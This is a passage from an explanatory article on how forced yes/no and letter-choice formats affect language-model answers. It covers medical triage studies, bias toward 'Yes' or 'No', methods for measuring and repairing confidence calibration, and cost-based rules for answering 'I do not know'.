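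If a model favors one answer when it does not know, the consequences also depend on the phrasing of the question. A model that knows nothing about warfarin and defaults to "No" would withhold a painkiller if asked about a patient on warfarin, "Can she safely take ibuprofen?" It would miss the danger if asked, "Is there a dangerous interaction between warfarin and ibuprofen?" A developer who has tested which answer a model favors can phrase the question so that a guess does less harm.

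### When a contract clause is valid or void

Lawyers might use the same format to review contracts. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) asked five models for one-word judgments on legal texts in English, German and Polish. A neutral question offered two labels, for example "What kind of clause is this? Just answer 'Valid' or 'Void'." Two other versions, "Is this clause valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", allowed only "Yes" or "No".

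The wording of the question changed many verdicts. On the English tasks, GPT-4o chose the second label ("Void" in this example) for 37% of items when the question was neutral. When the question was "Is this clause valid?", it gave the equivalent answer, "No", for 63%. The other four models also chose the second label or its equivalent 31% to 203% more often. The German and Polish tasks showed no consistent pattern.

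Braun concludes that models in English lean towards the word "No", whether it means agreement or disagreement. The counts for the "disagree" version don't support this. In that version "Yes" means that the clause is void, which is the second label. GPT-4o answered "Yes" for 57% of items, but judged only 37% void in the neutral version. All five models chose the second label more often than in the neutral version, even though they had to say "Yes" to choose it. Braun reports a rise in "No" answers because he compares them with the neutral answers for the second label, although "No" stands for the first label in the "disagree" version.

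The neutral version always listed the same label first, which may have made models choose it more often. If so, some of the apparent lean comes from the order of labels in the neutral question. Either way, a contract-review program could reach different verdicts on the same clause because a developer rephrased the question.

### Asking the question and its opposite

A developer can test for a bias toward "Yes" or "No" even if nobody knows the correct answers. The developer asks "Is it true that she can safely take ibuprofen for a week?" and then, in a separate conversation, "Is it false that she can safely take ibuprofen for a week?" Exactly one of these questions should get a "Yes".

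| "Is it true that...?" | "Is it false that...?" | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Consistently says it is safe |
| No | Yes | Consistently says it is not safe |
| Yes | Yes | One answer is wrong; possible lean towards "Yes" |
| No | No | One answer is wrong; possible lean towards "No" |

Over many pairs, Bhatt and Ivanova's bias score equals the share of pairs that a model answers "Yes" twice minus the share it answers "No" twice. Consistent pairs don't affect the score because their one "Yes" and one "No" cancel out. Suppose a model answers 100 pairs and is consistent on 70, says "Yes" twice on 8 and says "No" twice on 22. Its bias score is 0.08 − 0.22 = −0.14, a lean towards "No". The model's accuracy over all 200 answers can't be above 85%, because each of the 30 inconsistent pairs contains exactly one correct answer.

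Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, used paired questions to test 29 models. The 14,320 questions were about what follows from words such as "probably" and "might". In one example, they told the model that a man named Savir might be at a party and asked whether it is true that he will probably be there. The correct answer is "No", and it becomes "Yes" when the question begins "Is it false that". They turned off reasoning where the models allowed it.

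Each model's score was the lower of its accuracy on questions whose answer was "Yes" and its accuracy on questions whose answer was "No". A model that always gives the same word scores zero, and random guessing scores 50%. Only 9 of the 29 models scored above 50%.

| Model | Overall accuracy | Lower of the two accuracies | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.1% | 64.2% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.6% | 57.0% | No |
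| GPT-5.4-mini | 65.6% | 45.5% | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 55.6% | 21.8% | Yes |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 54.8% | 9.5% | Yes |

The smallest Qwen model answered "Yes" to almost every question and still got more than half right. Overall accuracy can therefore hide a bias toward one answer, especially if that test set has more questions with one correct answer than the other.

The opposite question needs careful wording. Opus 4.7 was right 78% of the time when the question asked whether a conclusion was "incorrect" or "invalid", but only 21% of the time when it asked whether the conclusion was "not correct" or "not valid". Some of these failures may be due to ambiguous wording. In English, "Is it not correct that he will be there?" is often a request for agreement, so "Yes" can mean that he will. "Is it false that" avoids this ambiguity and caused the smallest drop of the five wordings that Hasan and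 colleagues compared, from 71.0% to 58.4% on average across all models.

The check doubles the number of calls, and it cannot catch a firm false belief, because a model that holds one will answer both questions consistently and wrongly. But an inconsistent pair of answers is a good reason to send a case to a person, and the check can also be used on moral dilemmas, which have no agreed correct answers.

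Two "No" answers may also result from a flawed question. If the safety of ibuprofen depends on a dose that the prompt omits, a model might answer "No" to both "safe" and "unsafe" because neither is right without the dose. Offering "I do not know" gives the model a better option.

### The ChatGPT Health test

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a feature of its chatbot for health questions. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested how well it judged urgency, a task that doctors call triage. They wrote 60 patient cases and ran each in 16 versions, which varied details such as the patient's race and gender, for a total of 960 responses. The chatbot had to choose one of four letters:

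- A: monitor at home
- B: arrange a doctor's visit in the coming weeks
- C: be seen by a doctor within 24–48 hours
- D: go to the emergency room now

The prompt required an explanation of up to 150 words, then the letter, then a confidence percentage. The choice was forced, because the chatbot had to pick a letter even if it would normally ask a question first. But it could write out its reasoning before answering, so a ban on explanation can't account for the errors.

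ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies, or 51.6%. This figure, which attracted wide attention, rests on only four cases about two conditions. Of the 33 errors, 28 involved a worsening asthma attack and five involved diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. In an additional test on strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and tears in the aorta, the chatbot chose the emergency room in all 128 responses. For patients who could safely stay at home, it recommended care that was too urgent 64.8% of the time.

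A peer reviewer objected that the study forced the chatbot into discrete outputs, and suggested letting it answer freely and sorting its answers into the four levels afterwards. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that they had chosen the format because it made scoring reproducible and reduced subjective interpretation. They had not tested other wordings. They accepted that a single letter might not capture the "hedged, multi-contingency advice" of an open conversation, and added this to the paper's limitations.

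They also argued that real users would probably get worse results, because the test cases were complete and clearly written. This argument about the model's input doesn't answer the reviewer's objection, which was about the form of the model's answer.

### One asthma case, two formats

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested the objection in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They gave five models the same description of an asthma attack 25 times in each of two formats. One format required a letter from A to D, and the other let the model answer in its own words. The table shows how often the models recommended emergency care, the correct level.

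| Model | Letter required | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

For three models, whether the advice was right or wrong depended almost entirely on the format. No other single restriction, including a 150-word limit and a ban on clarifying questions, had a comparable effect.

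But this is only one case, and the result depended on how the patient's message was written. In a separate test with the full exam-style prompt, all five models chose the correct letter in every trial when the message was short and informal. With a longer informal message, Opus 4.6 was wrong in all five trials. The Claude models' perfect scores in the table therefore don't show that the format has no effect on them.

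The study has other weaknesses. Language models wrote the scenarios under a physician's direction and also judged which level each free-text answer matched. The researchers did not test ChatGPT Health itself because it was not available in their region.

### The original cases in four formats

An earlier version of the paper argued that letting models respond naturally restored their performance. Fraile Navarro and colleagues have since withdrawn that general claim because a second study suggested the opposite. In the second study, they ran six models in four formats on each of the 60 cases that Ramaswamy and colleagues had released. For the patient-style formats, a language model rewrote the cases as ordinary messages without changing any facts. A physician checked all 60 rewrites and had eight replaced.

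| Format | Answers at an acceptable level | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, with explanation and letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, free-text answer | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style message, free-text answer | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient-style message, one letter and no explanation | 84.4% | 20.8% |

The last column covers the same four emergency cases as the 51.6% figure. With the original prompt, the six models made far fewer errors than expected from that figure, and all of those errors were on the asthma case without test results. With free text, their error rate rose to 50%.

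The free-text answers help explain the rise. For the diabetic patient without test results, models typically advised checking glucose and ketones now, being seen the same day, and going to the emergency room if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. That advice falls between C, "within 24–48 hours", and D, "now", because the list has no option for "today". Two judges, also language models, were told to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions, and they often scored such answers as C. When the same patient's message ended by demanding one letter, the models giving advice chose D every time.

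Across all 60 cases, about 60% of the free-text answers made more urgent care depend on something the model didn't know, according to a keyword search. A conditional plan like this may be better advice than either letter because the patient can check the reading and act on it. A physician rated 20 of 23 sampled answers as safe.

Even so, scoring may not fully explain the 50% figure. The models generated new answers for each format, so they may really have recommended less urgent care when they wrote freely. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate a change in the advice from a change in how the judges scored it.

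Doctors also disagreed about the right answer. Ramaswamy and colleagues classed the asthma attack as an emergency, citing guidelines and signs in the test results that the patient's breathing might soon fail. The physician who audited the replication did not agree. Asthma accounts for 28 of the original 33 errors, so much of the headline figure depends on whether this one case was an emergency.

The patient-style message with a one-letter answer had the highest accuracy of the four formats. It is also the closest to the single-word format, since its prompt included the instruction "Do not include any explanation or extra words." Five of the six models had hidden reasoning set to a high level, which fits the earlier finding that a ban on explanation reduces accuracy little when a model can reason before it replies. The sixth, GPT-5.3 Instant, had no reasoning setting and also scored higher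 than with the original prompt, 86.7% against 81.7%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the ban, because the patient's message was also worded differently.

Forcing models to answer with a letter doesn't always make them underestimate urgency. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested the chatbots on 112 psychiatric cases using a similar four-letter scale. The chatbots rated 5.5% of emergencies too low, but 97.1% of all their errors rated urgency too high. Many patients with less urgent problems would have been told to hurry. The chatbots also gave reasons with their letters, so these results concern the fixed scale, not a ban on explanation.

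### Reading the case and choosing the letter

A format could distort the answer by changing how the model understands the case, or by interfering only when the model chooses an option. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of each inside three small open models, comparing single-letter answers with free text on the same 60 cases.

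The effect on accuracy differed by model. With patient-style messages, Gemma 3 4B was 16.7 points more accurate when it answered in free text than when it answered with a letter, while the larger Gemma 3 12B was 10.0 points more accurate with letters. Qwen3-8B was also more accurate with letters, by 6.7 points, but that difference could be chance.

They then trained simple classifiers to detect from a model's internal activity whether a case was an emergency. While the models processed the patient's description, these classifiers separated emergencies from other cases almost perfectly, and the format made no significant difference. Just before the models produced their letter, the signal was weaker. The models apparently represented the urgency internally, but their choices didn't fully reflect it. With 60 cases and three small models, this evidence is suggestive, and the format may also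 affect parts of the models that the study didn't measure.

They also tested whether the models preferred a certain letter. For each case, they tried all 23 other ways of assigning the letters to the four recommendations. A model with a fixed preference for "C" would keep choosing it whatever it meant, and the results ruled this out. The assignment still mattered for Gemma 3 4B, whose accuracy rose to about its free-text level when the letters were shuffled. A developer who uses lettered options can run the same test by shuffling the letters and checking whether the advice changes.

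### From four letters to "Yes" or "No"

The triage studies don't show how often a model would give the wrong answer to "Does this patient need emergency care now? Answer only Yes, No or I do not know." Models in those studies answered with letters, so a preference for the word "No" can't explain their errors, but it could add to them in a yes-or-no version. The errors may also have different consequences, because a wrong C still tells the patient to see a doctor within two days, while a wrong "No" gives no advice about when to seek care.

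A model also has to round its answer to fit fixed options, and having only two makes this worse. "Be seen today, and go to the emergency room if your ketones are high" doesn't fit "Yes" or "No". "I do not know" is a poor substitute because it hides that the model can identify what the patient should do next.

A developer can avoid some of this rounding by changing the list of options or the question. The triage scale could include "see a doctor today", and a yes-or-no program could allow "depends on missing information" and then ask for the missing reading. If the reading is already on file, the developer can put it in the prompt. In the test of the 60 original cases, all six models chose the emergency room for the diabetic patient in every format once the message included the laboratory results.

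## Can confidence still be read from a one-word answer?

A fixed list makes the model choose the best match among the allowed answers, and a one-word reply also hides how close the decision was. "Yes" looks the same whether the model gave it a probability of 0.51 or 0.99. A developer can often recover some of the model's confidence from token probabilities or by asking the model how likely its answer is to be correct. In models trained as assistants, the recovered confidence is usually too high. Developers can correct the average error by comparing confidence with known results, but the corrected scores are no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

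### Three sources of confidence

The cheapest source is the token probability, which the model computes anyway before it produces the word. Suppose that for the question about warfarin and ibuprofen, "Yes" has a probability of 0.48 and "No" has 0.32, with the rest on other openings. The confidence in "Yes" as against "No" is

$$c = \frac{p(\text{Yes})}{p(\text{Yes}) + p(\text{No})} = \frac{0.48}{0.48 + 0.32} = 0.60$$

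This division ignores the other ways the model could begin its answer, so a developer should also record how much probability they had. Mariya (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, checked this for models that had to answer medical exam questions with a single letter. A small Qwen model put practically all its probability on the permitted letters with one prompt ending, but only 26% with another.

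Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) introduced a method called P(True) in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. After the model answers, the developer sends a second prompt that repeats the question, gives the "Proposed Answer", and asks whether it is (A) True or (B) False. The probability the model assigns to "(A)" is used as the confidence. For their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were far more likely to be correct than its answers in general. But without worked examples in the prompt, the probabilities were poorly calibrated and typically close to 50%. A preference for one letter can also distort the result, so *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) randomly swaps which letter means "True".

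A developer can also ask the model to state its confidence, for example with "How likely is your answer to be correct, from 0 to 100?" This works even when a provider hides token probabilities. But the number is generated text like any other, and the model learned to write such numbers from people. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024) points out that most people judge their own confidence badly on unfamiliar tasks.

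In a strict single-word format, P(True) and stated confidence both need a second request because the first reply has no room for them.

### Calculating calibration error

Researchers usually measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort answers into groups by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

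$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{n} \left| \text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m \right|$$

Here n is the total number of answers and n_m is the number in group m. The results below are invented and cover 100 yes-or-no answers.

| Answers in group | Average confidence | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 95% | 48 (80%) | 15 points |
| 30 | 75% | 18 (60%) | 15 points |
| 10 | 55% | 5 (50%) | 5 points |

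The calibration error is 0.60 × 0.15 + 0.30 × 0.15 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.14. In this example, confidence is always higher than accuracy, by an average of 14 percentage points.

Confidence can have a low calibration error without being useful. The model got 71 of the 100 answers right, so a program that attached "71%" to every answer would have a calibration error of zero but wouldn't help anyone decide which answers to check. Researchers therefore also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. AUROC is 0.5 for the program that always reports 71% and about 0.64 for the answers in the table.

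### Why assistant training raises confidence

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting the next word. A model scores best when its probabilities match how often each word follows the preceding text, and this often makes base models fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. But *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) notes that neither pretraining nor later training on people's preferences requires the probability of an answer to match how often the answer is right. If many texts repeat a medical myth, a model can give the myth a high probability.

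Post-training often rewards whole answers, which pushes probabilities towards 0 and 1. Suppose "Yes" is correct for 70% of one kind of question, and the model can't distinguish those questions from the rest. If it answers "Yes" 70% of the time and "No" 30%, it is right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time, compared with 70% if it always answers "Yes". Rewarding correct answers therefore pushes the probability of "Yes" towards 1, although "Yes" is still correct only 70% of the time.

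Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, cite another cause, which is that the models that score replies during this training often favor confident ones, correct or not. The researchers compared base and assistant versions of six open models on MMLU, the test of academic knowledge, and measured calibration error over all four options of each question. The table shows four of the models.

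| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, assistant | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.245 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.421 |

All six assistants were more accurate than their base versions but worse calibrated. Calibration error rose by an average of 15.8 points. The chat format accounted for less than 3 of those points, so assistant training was the main cause.

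A different reward can reduce the problem. Under a Brier penalty, a model that states a probability p of being right receives a penalty of (1 − p)² if it is right and p² if it is wrong. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.29 for stating 99% and 0.21 for stating 70%, so the model does better by stating the accurate figure. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was most overconfident after training that rewarded only correctness and well calibrated after training with Brier-type rewards. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that, after training for calibration, most of a model's remaining errors came with low confidence. These methods are of little use to a developer who rents access to a finished model. *Calibration as a First-Class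 Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that standard training will keep damaging calibration until evaluations measure it.

### The model's own answers get extra confidence

Asking an assistant to check its own answer introduces another error. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models the same answers either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. Confidence was higher when the answer appeared as the model's own reply, by an average of 15.8 points with P(True), 18.1 points with stated percentages and 26.8 points when models chose from phrases such as "very high". This was true for both right and wrong answers.

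This suggests that developers can easily improve calibration by putting the question and answer into a new user message and asking how likely the answer is to be correct, instead of asking "Are you sure?" in the same conversation. In the experiment, this lowered calibration error by 9.8 points on average with P(True) and by more with the other two methods.

Researchers have reached different conclusions about whether stated confidence or token probabilities are better calibrated. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite 2023 work by Tian and colleagues, who found stated confidence better calibrated in assistants. But when Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested six assistants, all six had a larger calibration error with stated percentages than with token probabilities. This may be partly because they asked for a separate percentage for each of four options, three of which were wrong, and the percentages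 didn't have to add up to 100. The token probabilities did have to, so high confidence in one option left less for the others.

### Repairing confidence with known answers

Temperature scaling is the simplest repair. It divides the model's scores by a number T, called the temperature, before turning them into probabilities:

$$c_T = \frac{\exp(\ell(\text{Yes})/T)}{\exp(\ell(\text{Yes})/T) + \exp(\ell(\text{No})/T)}$$

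A temperature (T) above 1 moves confidence towards 0.50. With T = 2.5, a confidence of 0.99 becomes 0.86, 0.90 becomes 0.71, and 0.51 becomes 0.50. To choose T, the developer collects questions with known answers and finds the value that makes the correct answers most probable overall. Changing T doesn't affect whether "Yes" or "No" is more probable, or how questions rank by the model's confidence in its answers. With three or more options, the model's top choice still stays the same, but the ranking of questions can change.

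Kadavath and colleagues found that a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed an assistant's calibration on three tests. Mariya needed much stronger corrections for two open 7-billion-parameter models that answered medical exam questions by letter. Qwen's confidence in its answer was above 0.99 on 68.9% of the 2,816 English questions, but only 65.6% of those answers were right. Its probabilities were so extreme that giving every option 25% would have produced a better Brier score. A temperature of about 8.7 reduced calibration error from 0.39 to 0.07.

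Qwen's confidence could be corrected, and it also helped identify which answers were likely to be wrong. Mariya ranked the answers by the gap between the two highest-scoring options, an order that temperature scaling cannot change. The error rate was 43.9% across all questions but 9.8% among the fifth of answers with the largest gaps. A developer could therefore set a confidence threshold outside the model and send answers below it to a person.

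Scaling was much less useful for Jais, a model adapted for Arabic. On 4,927 Arabic medical questions, it cut Jais's calibration error from 0.31 to 0.04, lower than Qwen's on the English set. But Jais's AUROC was only 0.58, and scaling moved 98% of its answers to a confidence of roughly 27–35%, close to chance. Those scores correctly reflect how often Jais was wrong, but they barely help separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

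Venn-Abers prediction, another repair, gives a range instead of a single number. It starts from past answers with known results and fits a curve in which the chance that "Yes" is correct never falls as the model's score for "Yes" rises. For each new question it fits the curve twice, once as though the correct answer were "No" and once as though it were "Yes". This gives two probabilities, p₀ and p₁, and one combined estimate:

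$$p = \frac{p_1}{1 - p_0 + p_1}$$

Giovannotti and Gammerman (2024), in *Calibrated Large Language Models for Binary Question Answering*, applied this method to yes-or-no questions about short passages. For "Are New Balance and Nike the same company?", the two probabilities of "Yes" were 0.00 and 0.04, which combine to 0.038. When the question was whether the band System of a Down has two singers, they were 0.493 and 0.507, which combine to 0.5. This even split is reasonable because the passage lists one lead vocalist and a guitarist who also sings. A wide gap between the two probabilities would be a sign to the developer that there were too few similar examples. They report that the method outperformed temperature scaling and depended less on which tokens stood for the two answers.

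A related method, conformal prediction, returns a set of answers that contains the correct one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. In a yes-or-no program, a set with both words would be a reason to ask a person. Mariya found that the method reached its target rate in every test, but the sets were often too large to be useful. At 90%, Qwen's set contained one option for 23% of the English questions and all four options for 25%. The 90% rate is an average, so it could be lower for a particular kind of patient.

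All these repairs depend on new questions resembling the ones with known answers. A pharmacy that fits a temperature on common prescriptions can't assume it will hold for rare drugs. To improve the ranking itself, a developer has to add information. Kapoor and colleagues did this by training open models on answers graded right or wrong. About 1,000 graded answers were enough to beat prompting alone, but the developer needs access to the model's parameters.

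### Does reasoning first make confidence more reliable?

Reasoning before the answer often makes a model's stated confidence more accurate, but it can make token probabilities less useful. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with counterparts that share their base models but don't reason at length. Each model rated its confidence on a ten-level scale from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain". The reasoning models were better calibrated on every measure in 33 of 36 comparisons.

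Better accuracy doesn't explain the whole improvement. On a set of trivia questions, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5 was right 72.7% of the time and its counterpart without long reasoning 71.8%, but their calibration errors were 0.042 and 0.129. The counterpart gave about 85% or 95% confidence for more than 80% of its answers. The count of 33 is somewhat uncertain because the two main results tables give identical scores for two of the six reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3, on every dataset, which looks like a copying error.

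Yoon and colleagues then edited the Qwen2.5-based model's reasoning to find out which parts mattered. When they removed the passages in which the model considered other answers or went back over its steps, calibration error rose from 0.042 to 0.161, about as high as with no reasoning at all (0.150). Removing the passages about confidence itself had only a small effect, and forcing the model to reason for longer brought no clear gain. A ban on all reasoning, including hidden reasoning, may therefore worsen calibration even on factual questions where it hardly changes accuracy.

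*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reached a less favorable conclusion about four reasoning models, which often stated a confidence above 85% even when they were wrong. More reasoning improved calibration when it also raised accuracy. On graduate-level science questions, it raised accuracy by 10.8% and reduced calibration error by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, it barely raised accuracy and made calibration worse. On questions the models got wrong at every level of reasoning effort, more reasoning raised calibration error by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, apparently because the models became more confident in their wrong answers.

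These results are compatible because Yoon and colleagues compared reasoning models with other models, while Mei and colleagues mainly varied how much the same models reasoned. Some reasoning can help even if more does harm. All these models are from 2025 or earlier, but *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) still treats overconfidence in reasoning models as a problem that needs special training.

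Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to guess whether experts had labelled climate statements with low, medium, high or very high confidence. As they raised the limit on its reasoning from 0 to 384 tokens, its overconfidence about the statements grew from 6% to 21.3%. This is weaker evidence against long reasoning than it seems, because the model never rated its own answers. Web search raised its accuracy at guessing the labels from 45.0% to 88.3%, while the best amount of reasoning raised it by about 3 points. The labels appear in public reports, so the search may have found them.

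### When false alarms must be rare

A model with good accuracy and average calibration may still perform poorly at screening when false alarms must be rare. A hospital that uses a model to flag dangerous prescriptions might tolerate false alarms on only 1% of safe ones, because staff start to ignore a system that interrupts them too often. The developer raises the confidence needed for a flag until false alarms are that rare, then counts how many dangerous prescriptions the system still catches.

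In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test on two other tasks, detecting unsafe text and detecting answers that a source document doesn't support. They measured the token probability of the verdict, either immediately or after the model had written out its reasoning. Reasoning generally raised accuracy. But with false alarms limited to 1%, a Llama model trained to detect unsafe text caught 40.0% of it without reasoning and only 13.8% with reasoning. At those rates, if a program checked 1,000 safe prescriptions and 100 dangerous ones with at most 10 false alarms, it would catch 40 of the dangerous ones without reasoning and about 14 with it.

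Reasoning pushed the model's confidence to the extremes. In one case, the probability it gave that a safe message was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as it reasoned. When many wrong flags have scores of 99%, a program can't filter them out by confidence without also losing most of the correct flags. Without reasoning, more scores were in the middle, and wrong verdicts tended to have lower confidence than right ones.

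Once a model has written "so this message is unsafe", its one-word answer is almost certain to be "unsafe". The answer's token probability then mostly reflects how clearly the reasoning reached a conclusion, and much less how likely that conclusion is to be right. *CALIBER* (2026) makes a related distinction between confidence stated before reasoning, which is about whether the model can solve the question, and confidence stated afterwards, which is about whether a particular answer is correct.

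Stated confidence responded differently to reasoning. For the reasoning model QwQ-32B, at the 1% limit on false alarms, the average share of unsafe text caught was:

| Source of confidence | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Stated confidence | 10.0% | 15.5% |

Reasoning improved stated confidence, as Yoon and colleagues also found, but token probabilities without reasoning were still about twice as good. One weakness of stated confidence is that models use only a few round numbers. If 5% of safe messages get the same top score of 95, any threshold flags either all of them, which exceeds the 1% limit, or none of them.

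Reasoning sometimes improves detection. On questions about Covid research, QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of unsupported answers with reasoning and 26.6% without. Averaging the two scores for each case raised detection to 79.2%, and on the other document-based sets the average generally matched or beat the better of the two methods. A developer with access to token probabilities could therefore run each case both with and without reasoning and average the scores.

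### Showing the model other possible answers

Overconfidence may also come from failing to consider alternatives. In *Mind the Confidence Gap*, Chhikara (2025) asked six models 4,326 factual questions from SimpleQA, first without answer choices and then with four, one correct and three plausible but wrong. GPT-4o's calibration error fell from 0.450 to 0.037, and every other model's fell too.

Most of this improvement in calibration probably came from higher accuracy. Because the correct answer was on the list, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 35.1% to 73.4%, a gain of 38 points, while its calibration error fell by 41 points. If a model's confidence is always too high and doesn't change, each extra point of accuracy removes about a point of calibration error. The smaller Llama 3 8B showed the same pattern: its accuracy rose by 39 points and its calibration error fell by 45. The wrong answers on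 the list may have lowered confidence a little, but the experiment gives little evidence of a large effect.

A developer who doesn't know the correct answer can't make such a list, but Kadavath and colleagues tested a version that doesn't require knowing it. They generated five answers from the model, showed them to it, and asked whether a particular one was true. This significantly improved P(True) on short-answer questions. For yes-or-no questions, the five answers would contain at most two different words, so it would make more sense to show the model several short arguments or more specific answers, such as "safe at a low dose". None of these studies tested this.

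### What the word alone tells a user

A person who receives only "Yes" can at best know how often the model is right on similar questions, and even a well-tested average can be misleading for a single answer. Franck and colleagues used a second model to assign probabilities to GPT-4's free-text replies to 9,427 yes-or-no questions, then grouped the questions by those probabilities. Overall accuracy was 80.8%, excluding cases where "I don't know" was the most probable label. It was 88.4% where "Yes" was clearly ahead, 77.1% where "No" was clearly ahead, and 59.4% in an unclear group that made up about a quarter of all questions. A user who saw only the word and the overall figure would overestimate accuracy in the unclear group by about 21 percentage points.

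A user also can't tell from one word whether the model would give the same answer again. With random sampling, a model that gives "Yes" a probability of 0.51 would answer "No" in almost half of all repeats. The user can test this by asking the question ten times in separate conversations. Six "Yes" and four "No" would show that the decision was close. Ten identical answers are weaker evidence than they seem, because a model can repeat the same mistake. Some software also always picks the most probable token, so even a probability of 0.51 produces "Yes" every time.

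A user can ask the model for a confidence percentage in a separate conversation, but can't tell how reliable "90%" is unless someone has compared the model's percentages with how often it was right on similar questions. A hospital or a software company can make that comparison, but a patient at home usually can't.

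## When is "I do not know" the right answer?

"I do not know" is the right answer when both "Yes" and "No" would do more expected harm than declining. How sure a model has to be before it answers therefore depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do and how much harm declining would do. "Yes" can require a very different level of certainty from "No". Most tests of language models give "I do not know" the same score as a mistake, which makes guessing the better strategy.

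### A rule for three answers

Suppose a town's emergency office asks a model, "Does the town need to evacuate tonight? Answer only Yes, No or I do not know." Let *p* be the probability that "Yes" is correct. A wrong "Yes" causes a loss of *a*, because thousands of people leave home unnecessarily. A wrong "No" causes a loss of *b*, because people stay in the path of a flood. Abstaining causes a loss of *c*, because a human forecaster's review takes time and work. A correct answer causes no loss.

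"Yes" is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)a. "No" is wrong with probability p, so its expected cost is pb. "Yes" is cheaper than abstaining when (1 − p)a < c, and "No" is cheaper when pb < c. Solving both for p gives the rule:

$$\text{Yes if } p > 1 - \frac{c}{a}, \qquad \text{No if } p < \frac{c}{b}, \qquad \text{otherwise abstain}$$

If a = 10, b = 100 and c = 4, missing a flood is ten times as bad as a needless evacuation. The model should then answer "Yes" if p is above 0.60, "No" if it is below 0.04, and "I do not know" in between. It has to be much more confident to say "No" (over 96%) than to say "Yes" (over 60%).

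| Probability that "Yes" is correct | Cost of "Yes" | Cost of "No" | Cost of abstaining | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 9.8 | 2 | 4 | No |
| 0.30 | 7 | 30 | 4 | I do not know |
| 0.80 | 2 | 80 | 4 | Yes |

The same numbers could apply to "Does this patient need emergency care now?", where a wrong "Yes" leads to an unnecessary trip and a wrong "No" leaves an emergency untreated. For "Can she safely take ibuprofen?", a wrong "Yes" is the worse error because it may cause internal bleeding. With a = 100 and b = 10, the model should say "Yes" only if the probability that "Yes" is correct is above 0.96, and "No" only if it is below 0.40.

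Abstaining can also be too expensive to be worth it. As c rises, the two thresholds move towards each other, and they meet when

$$c = \frac{ab}{a + b}$$

In the evacuation example this is about 9.1, which is also the highest expected loss that a forced choice can have if the model chooses well. Without the option to abstain, the model should say "Yes" whenever p is above a/(a + b), or about 0.09, and at that probability both answers have an expected loss of about 9.1. Abstaining can never be the best choice if its loss is higher than this. If the loss from waiting for the forecaster rises from 4 in the afternoon to 12 in the evening, when the water is an hour away, "I do not know" is a good answer only in the afternoon.

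A forced choice can also produce a "Yes" that is probably false. At p = 0.30, the town is unlikely to need an evacuation, but "Yes" still carries less expected harm than "No", so it is good advice even though it is a poor prediction. A reader who sees only the word can't tell whether it means that a flood is likely or that the risk is too dangerous to ignore. A developer can reduce the confusion by asking either "Is a flood more likely than not?" or "Should the town evacuate?", depending on which answer the program needs.

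### Chow's rule and the price of fewer errors

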